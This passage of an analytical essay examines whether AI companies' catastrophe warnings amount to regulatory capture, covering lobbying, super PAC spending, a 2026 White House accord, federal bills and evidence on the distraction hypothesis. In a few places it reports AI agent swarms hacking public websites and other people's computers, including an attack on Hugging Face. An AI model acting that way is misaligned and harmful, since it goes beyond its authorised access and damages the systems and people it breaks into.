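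One person can be both a Baptist, who supports a ban on alcohol out of conviction, and a bootlegger, who profits from it. Amodei may be both when he asks for safety laws that he believes in and that also suit Anthropic. Knowing who profits from a rule doesn't settle whether the rule is a good one, since drinking may do harm even if bootleggers profit from the ban.

### What a capturing company would want

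If companies warn of catastrophe to turn regulation to their advantage, we would expect them to seek rules that burden their rivals more than themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, and 10% for a start-up with $50 million. A large company that wanted to use the law against small rivals would want it to cover every developer. If lawmakers exempted firms with less than $500 million in revenue, the start-up would pay nothing and no covered firm would pay more than 1%.

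A company can also gain from a law that requires what it already does. Anthropic published its safety policy in 2023, two years before California required large developers to have one, so complying took little extra work. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also published similar policies by 2025, which limits any advantage Anthropic has over its closest competitors.

A company might also support a mild law to avoid a severe one. This is self-interested, but it isn't meant to hurt competitors, who benefit from the mild law just as much.

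### What the companies lobbied for

In September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 were not in themselves "high-risk", a label that would have brought heavy duties under the planned AI Act. Time magazine obtained the paper through freedom-of-information requests and published its contents in June 2023, weeks after Altman had asked the US Senate for regulation. OpenAI wanted the duties to depend on how somebody used a model, which would have moved much of the burden from developers to their customers, such as a firm using a model to screen job applicants. The change would have helped Google as much as OpenAI, so the paper looks like ordinary lobbying for lighter rules.

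California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, is a better test of the companies' motives. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and submit to audits, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. LeCun, Ng and Andreessen's firm opposed the bill, largely because they thought it would damage open-source AI. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't shut down other people's copies. If OpenAI had wanted regulation to get rid of open-source rivals, it should have welcomed SB 1047, but it opposed the bill, writing that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill would slow innovation.

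Anthropic first asked for amendments to remove the state's power to sue over poor safety practices before any catastrophe had happened, and the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, largely agreed. Anthropic then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because smaller and cheaper models might be just as dangerous.

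Wiener introduced another, milder bill in 2025, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed it, but OpenAI did not. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had made similar commitments to the federal government or under a European code. Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

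New York similarly softened its RAISE Act. The legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025, and Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised it as too broad and a risk to smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law before she signed it in December. OpenAI and Anthropic then spoke in its favour, while calling for a federal standard.

| Company | Public warning | Lobbying position |
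|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 extinction statement | For licences in 2023, against SB 1047 in 2024, for a federal override of state AI laws in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the statement and later put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25% | For a softened SB 1047 in 2024, for SB 53 and against a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 |
| Google | Hassabis signed the statement | Against SB 1047 in 2024, for a federal override in 2025 |
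| Meta | LeCun did not sign, and Mark Zuckerberg has played down the danger | Against SB 1047 in 2024, money for candidates who oppose state AI rules in 2025 |

OpenAI and Google warned of extinction and then lobbied much as Meta did, although Meta had given no such warning. This is weak evidence of regulatory capture, since the two companies mostly fought the rules they were supposedly trying to obtain. It better supports the complaint that they endorsed regulation in general but opposed specific legislation.

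Altman's 2023 proposal for licences is the main exception, because licences often keep new competitors out of a market. He said at the time that the rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies or open-source developers working below a certain level of capability. OpenAI later dropped the proposal, which it had little reason to do if it had issued the warnings to get licences introduced.

Anthropic is the only one of the four whose lobbying mostly matched its warnings, so the charge of regulatory capture must rest mainly on Anthropic. The thresholds in the laws it supported count against that charge. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic would have been exempt in 2023, so the threshold protects the kind of start-up that could overtake it. In July 2025 Anthropic had suggested a cut-off of around $100 million in revenue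 or $1 billion in research spending. That would have covered smaller firms than the laws do, but not every developer.

These laws are also cheap for the companies they do cover. A violation of California's SB 53 can cost a developer up to $1 million. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every 11 minutes. Its support for SB 53 is therefore consistent with wanting a mild law instead of a severe one. That explanation is less convincing for its 2026 request for a national law that would let the government block unsafe models, including Anthropic's own.

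Export controls on AI chips fit the prediction best, though they get less attention in arguments about capture. Anthropic wants tighter controls on exports to China. Such controls hold back its Chinese rivals and cost Nvidia sales, but they cost Anthropic nothing and might leave more chips for American buyers. Amodei has made a serious case for them on national security grounds for years. In Yandle's terms, though, they resemble the Sunday closing laws that Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they profited.

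### Two political networks

The disagreement among the companies has reached election campaigns. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker quoted in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks.

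Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. According to its mission statement, quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), it exists to oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China gain AI superiority or make AI's benefits harder to deliver. This message includes the developers' promise of benefits but not their warning of catastrophe. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April.

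Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Its associated advocacy group, Public First Action, opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard, and supports chip export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February, citing both AI's "enormous benefits" and its "considerable risks" (Anthropic, 2026). It gave another $20 million in July.

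Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first gift as money for candidates. But Anthropic said in its July announcement that both gifts were for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence elections. A group that has $40 million for policy work can still ask its other donors to pay for campaigns, which weakens the restriction. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found in federal records that Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

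The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge puts the combined total at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and wanted AI regulation.

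Brockman had spent money to defeat a politician who wrote a law that OpenAI welcomed after the governor softened it. The money was his and his wife's, and his politics do not bind OpenAI. In November, he and Altman published a call for standards to keep people in control of AI. Voters therefore had conflicting evidence about what OpenAI's leaders thought of regulation.

The spending achieved less than either side hoped. Early on, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future backed had won their primaries, according to CNBC, but many super PACs improve their records by backing likely winners. White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the AI and cryptocurrency money in competitive races went to losers. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a losing Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data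 Center Darline". By then the networks had grown cautious, and Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### From licences to opportunity

Officials' reactions to the warnings have changed a good deal since 2023. On 16 May that year, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and proposed an agency to license the most capable models. Richard Durbin, a Democrat, couldn't recall large companies ever having come to the Senate to plead for regulation. John Kennedy, a Republican, asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself, which was in effect an invitation to regulatory capture. Altman declined, saying that he loved his current job.

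The senators who led the hearing, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, proposed a licensing body that September. Congress did not create one.

In November 2023 Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The declaration by 28 countries and the European Union began with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and went on to warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments had adopted the developers' language almost entirely but had not adopted binding rules. Several companies agreed voluntarily to let governments test their models. More than 100 civil society groups and experts complained that the summit shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI while including big technology companies.

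People who suspect regulatory capture can point to the summit's guest list. The summit gave the companies status and required very little of them. But it also led Britain and the United States to set up government institutes that could test the companies' claims, which a company that was exaggerating would not have wanted.

By the Paris summit of February 2025, the American government was emphasising AI's promised benefits over the warnings. Vice President JD Vance told his audience there to be suspicious of warnings, and said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. Andreessen had made the same argument. But most of the incumbents were by then lobbying against strict rules, so the administration gave most of them what they wanted by opposing regulation, even though it did so partly for fear of helping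 large companies.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the same shift, from the licensing proposals and safety summit of 2023 to federal opposition to state AI laws. It also describes an emerging consensus on modest rules requiring developers to publish and follow their safety plans. The companies' warnings had helped put catastrophe on the agenda, but the requirements that became law were mostly for documentation.

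### Congress in September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's call for a slowdown brought the warning back to Congress's attention. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", Axios reported. Ted Cruz, a Republican among the loudest advocates of beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said AI needed guardrails. Senator John Kennedy planned a bill for an AI "kill switch", and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were mandatory safeguards and testing (Common Dreams, 2026, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*).

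These lawmakers accepted the warning but not the claim that usually comes with it, that a careful company should build the technology. Murphy treated the companies as the source of the danger. If Anthropic had hoped that fear would make Congress trust it more than its rivals, this was a bad result. A ban on superintelligence would prevent Anthropic from carrying out the business plan in its prospectus.

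Some members of Congress also wanted to keep the largest companies from writing the rules. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Russell Fry, a Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses, and that the caucus would begin work on a federal framework. Blumenthal and Hawley demanded a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess AI systems, and wrote, "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

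None of this led to a quick vote. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor. Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a recess that lasted until after the election, and warned against smothering American innovation.

President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and asked in the same post when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His former adviser Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking rules to help itself, whereas Trump thought strong rules would ruin the companies that asked for them. These views are hard to reconcile if they refer to the same rules.

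### The accord of 29 September

Two weeks later Trump had lunch at the White House with Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and other executives. Afterwards he announced that they had signed a voluntary accord that included internal and external reviews of their technology. "They're going to be policing each other," he told reporters, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026) reported that he promised never to stifle AI, which he expected to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. That morning, *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (ABC News, 2026) had reported his view that the United States "rejects" any global attempt to regulate AI. Vance again said he preferred working with the companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils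 ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), Trump and the CEOs of AI companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for independent audits and for protections against AI systems accessing computers without authorisation. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee safety and backed the rapid expansion of data centres. In return, the companies would give more money to local schools or reduce energy costs.

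The accord has since gained deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. An auditor hired by a company has a reason to please it, which is the problem Karpf saw in Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Still, the deadlines are an improvement on the general promises made at Bletchley, because the public can see whether a company has missed them.

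The accord favoured the industry, whose members accepted audits but kept control of their products and got the president's support for data centres. The companies' warnings may have created the pressure for an accord, but the companies that gave them gained no visible advantage over the others. Huang and Zuckerberg, who had played down the danger of runaway AI, got the same terms as Amodei, who had called for a slowdown. The optimists seem to have had the influence in the White House. Huang sat at Trump's right at the lunch, and The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026) names him and Sacks as the president's advisers on the subject.

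### From the June draft to the December bills

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, ArcaMax reported. In exchange, it would have blocked state laws specifically on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

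A bill like this could favour large developers, even though it covers only them, by replacing several sets of state rules with one that might be weaker. But industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The lawyer Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but judged it worse than nothing because it would override so many state laws (*Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock, 2026).

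In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, whose duties increase with a developer's size. It too would have set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

By early December the main proposals had become much stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

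- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties. The regulator could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow.

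MONITOR revives the proposal for AI licensing, which OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for in 2023 and called disastrous in 2025. Critics will accuse him of regulatory capture if he supports it again and of hypocrisy if he opposes it. Whether a small developer could get a licence at a reasonable cost matters more.

SAFE is close to what Amodei asked for in September, with embedded evaluators and a managed pace. Whether it would favour Anthropic depends on how the regulator sets the limits. If every developer had to slow down by the same proportion, the leader would stay ahead, but if the limits applied only to the most advanced models, competitors could catch up. The liability rule would expose Anthropic to the same lawsuits as its rivals, and Anthropic has a more valuable business to lose than most of them. Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to come into force, which is long enough for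 several generations of models at the speed Amodei describes.

The companies' clearest loss came when policymakers dropped the proposed override of state laws. OpenAI and Google had asked for an override, and Leading the Future spent heavily supporting candidates who might pass one.

### What officials believe

Surveys can measure how much officials' views have changed, though few have covered extinction. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, and 504 in May and June 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose by 25 percentage points among Republicans, to 68%, and by nine among Democrats, to 84%.

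Officials also grew gloomier about the long run. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be good fell from 37% to 22%, and the share who expected it to be bad rose from 35% to 55%.

The second wave coincided with Altman's Senate testimony and the extinction statement, but any effect of these warnings is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT, which came out between the waves and which officials could try for themselves. Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out other influences during the year. The officials also worried mostly about more familiar harms. Large majorities expected more surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%) by 2050, and the most popular policy was stricter data privacy (80%).

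Their other preferences would not suit a company seeking protection from competition. Fifty-eight per cent favoured stronger antitrust rules, which governments use against firms with too much market power. Yet 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Officials who lack knowledge may have to rely on the companies for it, which can lead to regulatory capture even without bribery or bad faith.

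An experiment on state legislators suggests that stories about AI engage them about as much as expert information does. Before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 legislators about AI, and measured who engaged with the material. A vivid warning or promise from a chief executive might therefore get a legislator's attention without much evidence behind it. However, the experiment measured attention to emails, not how legislators voted.

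### Warnings, incidents and elections

Several of the proposals predate the September warnings. The Great American AI Act came out in June and the FRONTIER Act in July, and Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced their bill the year before. Solender writes that the warnings gave existing proposals new life.

There is a strong case that policymakers were responding to what AI agents had done rather than to the companies' warnings. When Blumenthal and Hawley pressed for a vote, they cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites and systems, which they said had removed their remaining doubts. Axios reported that the attack on Hugging Face had already rattled Washington before Coxon resigned. Bullock puts the turning point earlier, in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, and says the White House had dismissed national security risks from AI for months before then. That announcement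 is hard to classify because it was both a company's warning and news of a real capability.

A comparison with 2023 suggests that the incidents mattered. That year the heads of three leading laboratories warned of extinction, a Senate subcommittee listened respectfully, and Congress passed no law to regulate their models. In 2026 the warnings were similar, but agents had actually broken into other people's computers, and lawmakers drafted much stronger bills. But the incidents can't explain everything, because the Hugging Face attack happened in July and the burst of new bipartisan efforts came in the week after AI company employees spoke out in September. Most plausibly, the incidents led lawmakers to believe the warnings, and lawmakers learned from the warnings what the incidents might lead to. Don Beyer, a Democrat, said in September that he hoped warnings like these would help his colleagues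 see the need for broad regulation. He has since helped write the SAFE AI Act.

In the November election, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and most of the Republicans whom the AI committees backed in close races lost. Democrats will take control of Congress in January. Even a politician unfamiliar with the debate about catastrophic risk could have concluded from these results that being tough on AI companies was politically safe, and that protecting them against state laws would bring little benefit.

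## Do warnings of future catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

The people who voted against data centres in November objected to something companies are building now, while the main federal bills mostly address what the most advanced models might do. Some critics partly blame warnings of catastrophe for mismatches like this. Their distraction hypothesis is that talk of extinction lowers concern about harms that AI already causes.

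In June 2023 the editors of the journal Nature published a piece headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They compared warnings of catastrophe to "a magician's sleight of hand", as the philosopher Huw Price (2024) recounts in *Big bang, low bar*, and complained that a small group of technologists was dominating the debate over regulation. Hanna and Bender argued in Scientific American that year that speculation about future systems diverts attention from demonstrated harms and benefits AI companies.

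Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the industry, repeated the charge in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* on 1 October 2026. She said that Musk, Altman and Amodei market their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She thinks they want "self-policing" so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws.

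Among other critics, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that the warnings leave out data centres and AI weapons. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI poses many real risks but thinks a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" has made matters worse.

These critics make at least three claims, which need different evidence. Warnings might make the public less concerned about present harms, take up news coverage and legislative time, or let companies choose which harms people discuss. The second could be true without the first being true, since a senator may have time for only one AI bill a year even if her voters worry about both present and future harms.

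### What people worry about after reading the headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, each of whom took part in only one. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

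Participants in three groups saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the responses.

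Participants then rated AI's capability to cause existential harms, immediate harms and benefits. After the first study, Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how serious it would be, so they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact. The table shows the change in average rating among people who read the existential headlines. The p-values in brackets are adjusted for testing 69 hypotheses, a few of which would otherwise look significant by chance.

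| Rating (scale) | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harms (1–5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause existential harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability to cause immediate harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
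| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

If warnings distracted individual readers, the figures for immediate harms should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, although only the 0.18 in Study 1 is clearly different from zero after the adjustment. In Study 3, participants in every group thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact, which is strange if they took "existential" literally.

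The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The critics would predict this, since a biased hiring program may look less serious to somebody who has just read about extinction. But Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce the fall. Its result was +0.11, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 (calculated from the p-value), so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely for that sample. The studies could differ because of chance, because only Study 2 included British participants, or because participants rated one statement about each kind of outcome in Study 2 and several in Study 3. The safest conclusion is that the headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms.

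The ratings also let participants avoid choosing between risks. A participant can rate both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, but a charity has to decide how to split a limited budget between them. The first two studies included a ranking task, which does force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test of the distraction hypothesis on the ratings.

### Why five headlines can't settle the matter

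A few minutes of reading is a poor test of the effect of years of news. By 2024 many participants, including those in the control group, had probably heard that AI might destroy humanity, so five more headlines may have added little. If repeated warnings reduce concern about other harms, they may already have done so in the control group.

More importantly, the experiment measured how people respond to headlines they are shown, not how editors choose which stories to run. A newspaper that drops an investigation of a welfare algorithm to cover a chief executive's warning has diverted attention even if no reader becomes less worried about algorithms. Likewise, a legislator can hold a hearing on superintelligence instead of one on surveillance without changing her mind about surveillance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems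 as if they were human, takes the experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but not as an answer about institutional agendas, funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

### News, searches and grants

Existential risk makes up a fairly small share of news coverage in the best count, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to find 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. An article could fall into several categories.

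| Category of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice the share for existential risk. Even if every article that mentioned existential risk had replaced one about a present harm, that would be only about one article in fourteen. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that warnings of catastrophe had crowded everything else out of the news.

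Lennard's complaint about data centres has more support, since coverage mentioned existential risk almost four times as often as environmental harm. But environmental harm may have received little coverage for other reasons, and voters had clearly noticed the data centres by November 2026.

The count gives equal weight to a front-page story and a short item on page 20, and it misses many articles behind paywalls. Allaham and colleagues checked a sample of the language model's work and found that it had put about 15% into a wrong and irrelevant category. The count also ends almost two years before Coxon's resignation, and the share for existential risk may well have been much higher in September 2026. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) supports the general picture for the earlier period, finding that news media put more weight on tangible harms to society than research papers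 did.

Judging by searches and grants, interest in present harms did not obviously collapse after the open letters of 2023. Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" were all higher after that spring than in the months before it. After adjusting for overall interest in AI, though, people searched for "copyright" somewhat less when they searched more for existential risk.

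In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. Ford also gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, up from $1 million over three. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so these figures don't rule out a slower shift of money towards catastrophic risk. Nobody knows what the foundations would have given without the warnings.

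The critics have better evidence from diplomacy. At the Bletchley summit that month, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The British organisers had explained that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle subjects like fairness and rights. That is a reasonable division of labour, but it meant that heads of government and chief executives spent most of their time together on future risks.

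### The argument, premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn the distraction hypothesis into a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies focus public debate on future risks, and leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.
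2. If it has these effects, it distracts from real harms that AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. Most of the group are philosophers, though Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Their version of the argument is also easier to attack than it needs to be, because it requires all four effects, when a critic could rely on just one if it were large enough.

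The claim that the warnings attract investment is the weakest. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's release is a simpler explanation for that than the warnings are. More investment also wouldn't necessarily draw attention away from present harms, since some of it could pay for work on them.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that tobacco and energy companies also had great influence over policy, usually while playing down their products' dangers, so AI executives owe their access more to money and power than to talk of extinction. This is a convincing account of why politicians invite Altman to speak, but Gebru could accept it and still object that he uses the time to talk about superintelligence.

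Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies steer debate towards the future. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in 2024 called inaccurate and biased output from Gemini's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. But Pichai was responding to a scandal he could hardly ignore, so his response shows little about which subjects companies choose to raise. The company documents that Saeri and colleagues studied are better evidence. In them, far more of the large AI developers acknowledged discrimination, a present harm, than misalignment, a more speculative one. However, the sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, and a paragraph in an annual report attracts much less notice than an interview warning of catastrophe.

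A fairer way to test the critics' suspicion would be to track executives' statements over time. If executives use warnings to change the subject, they should warn more often when journalists or courts press them about present harms.

In January 2025, Swoboda and colleagues had a strong reply to the claim that catastrophe takes up legislators' time. Governor Newsom had signed bills on deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI had also covered bias, fraud and job losses. Their reply is weaker now because Trump has revoked Biden's order, California and New York have passed laws on the most powerful models, and the three leading federal bills concentrate on those models too. This is the best support for the claim. Still, the agents' break-ins probably did as much as the warnings to produce the federal bills,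 and none of the three would override stronger state laws, including laws on deepfakes or discrimination.

Even if all four effects were real, the second premise would hold only if attention to one risk reduced attention to others. Swoboda and colleagues point out that concern about one risk can increase concern about others. They concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, a regulator could make developers remove biased and toxic material from their training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction. The argument therefore does not prove that the warnings cause a large distraction, but a smaller one remains quite possible.

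### When is attention misplaced?

If the warnings do take time away from present harms, whether that is bad depends on how much time the future danger deserves. Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be to deserve serious attention. He accuses Nature's editors of forgetting this when they dismissed "fearmongering narratives". He offers the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

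One objection is that anyone could then demand attention by inventing a terrible enough threat. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny and that leading scientists are among those worried. Critics such as Bender and Hanna do not accept those probabilities. In a passage from their book, quoted in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026), they call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin, or even nonexistent. Much of the disagreement about distraction is therefore about how likely catastrophe is, which data on news coverage can't settle.

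Price's rule is also limited, because it can show that a risk deserves attention but not how much. He wants people to work on both kinds of risk, partly because regulation has to deal with both, but he admits that time and money are finite.

Not all critics of the companies want less fear. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, treats the reported dangers as a reason to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively". If voters respond as Futrelle hopes, the warnings could lead to rules, such as liability for the damage a model causes, that also help with present harms.

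### Institutions and resilience

Some researchers take AI's power seriously without making catastrophe their main concern. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI could transform society as electricity and the internet did, without being a separate species or a superintelligence. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) develop this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and announce a research organisation, STABL, to pursue it. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on those capabilities.

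Kapoor and colleagues criticise two other positions. Many AI chief executives, they say, expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, and some of the industry's strongest critics share this assumption, so they focus on slowing AI down. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and insist that technology adapt to them. In medicine, the first group promises rapid cures, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make the trials faster, perhaps by testing drugs partly in computer simulations. Their criticism is a little unfair to Amodei, who proposed reforms to drug approval in June.

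Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they plan to measure it. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. The group will repeat the tests as models improve.

Their approach to risk bears most directly on the distraction hypothesis. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on aligning models or stopping their spread. They want a range of defences, and say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Building resilience can often protect against both present harms and future catastrophe. A hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is better protected against a criminal gang today and a swarm of AI agents later. Resilience would do less for a job applicant rejected by a biased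 program, or for anyone facing a superintelligence capable of killing everybody, so governments would still have to decide how to divide their effort between present and future harms.

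## Does admitting danger protect a company's reputation?

A warning can help the company that gives it even if it distracts nobody and wins no favourable law. People discount a seller's praise for its own product, but a seller who volunteers a serious fault may look honest because it has less obvious reason to lie. On the reputational reading, admitting danger also attracts employees and customers who care about safety, and it lets the company say after an accident that it had warned people.

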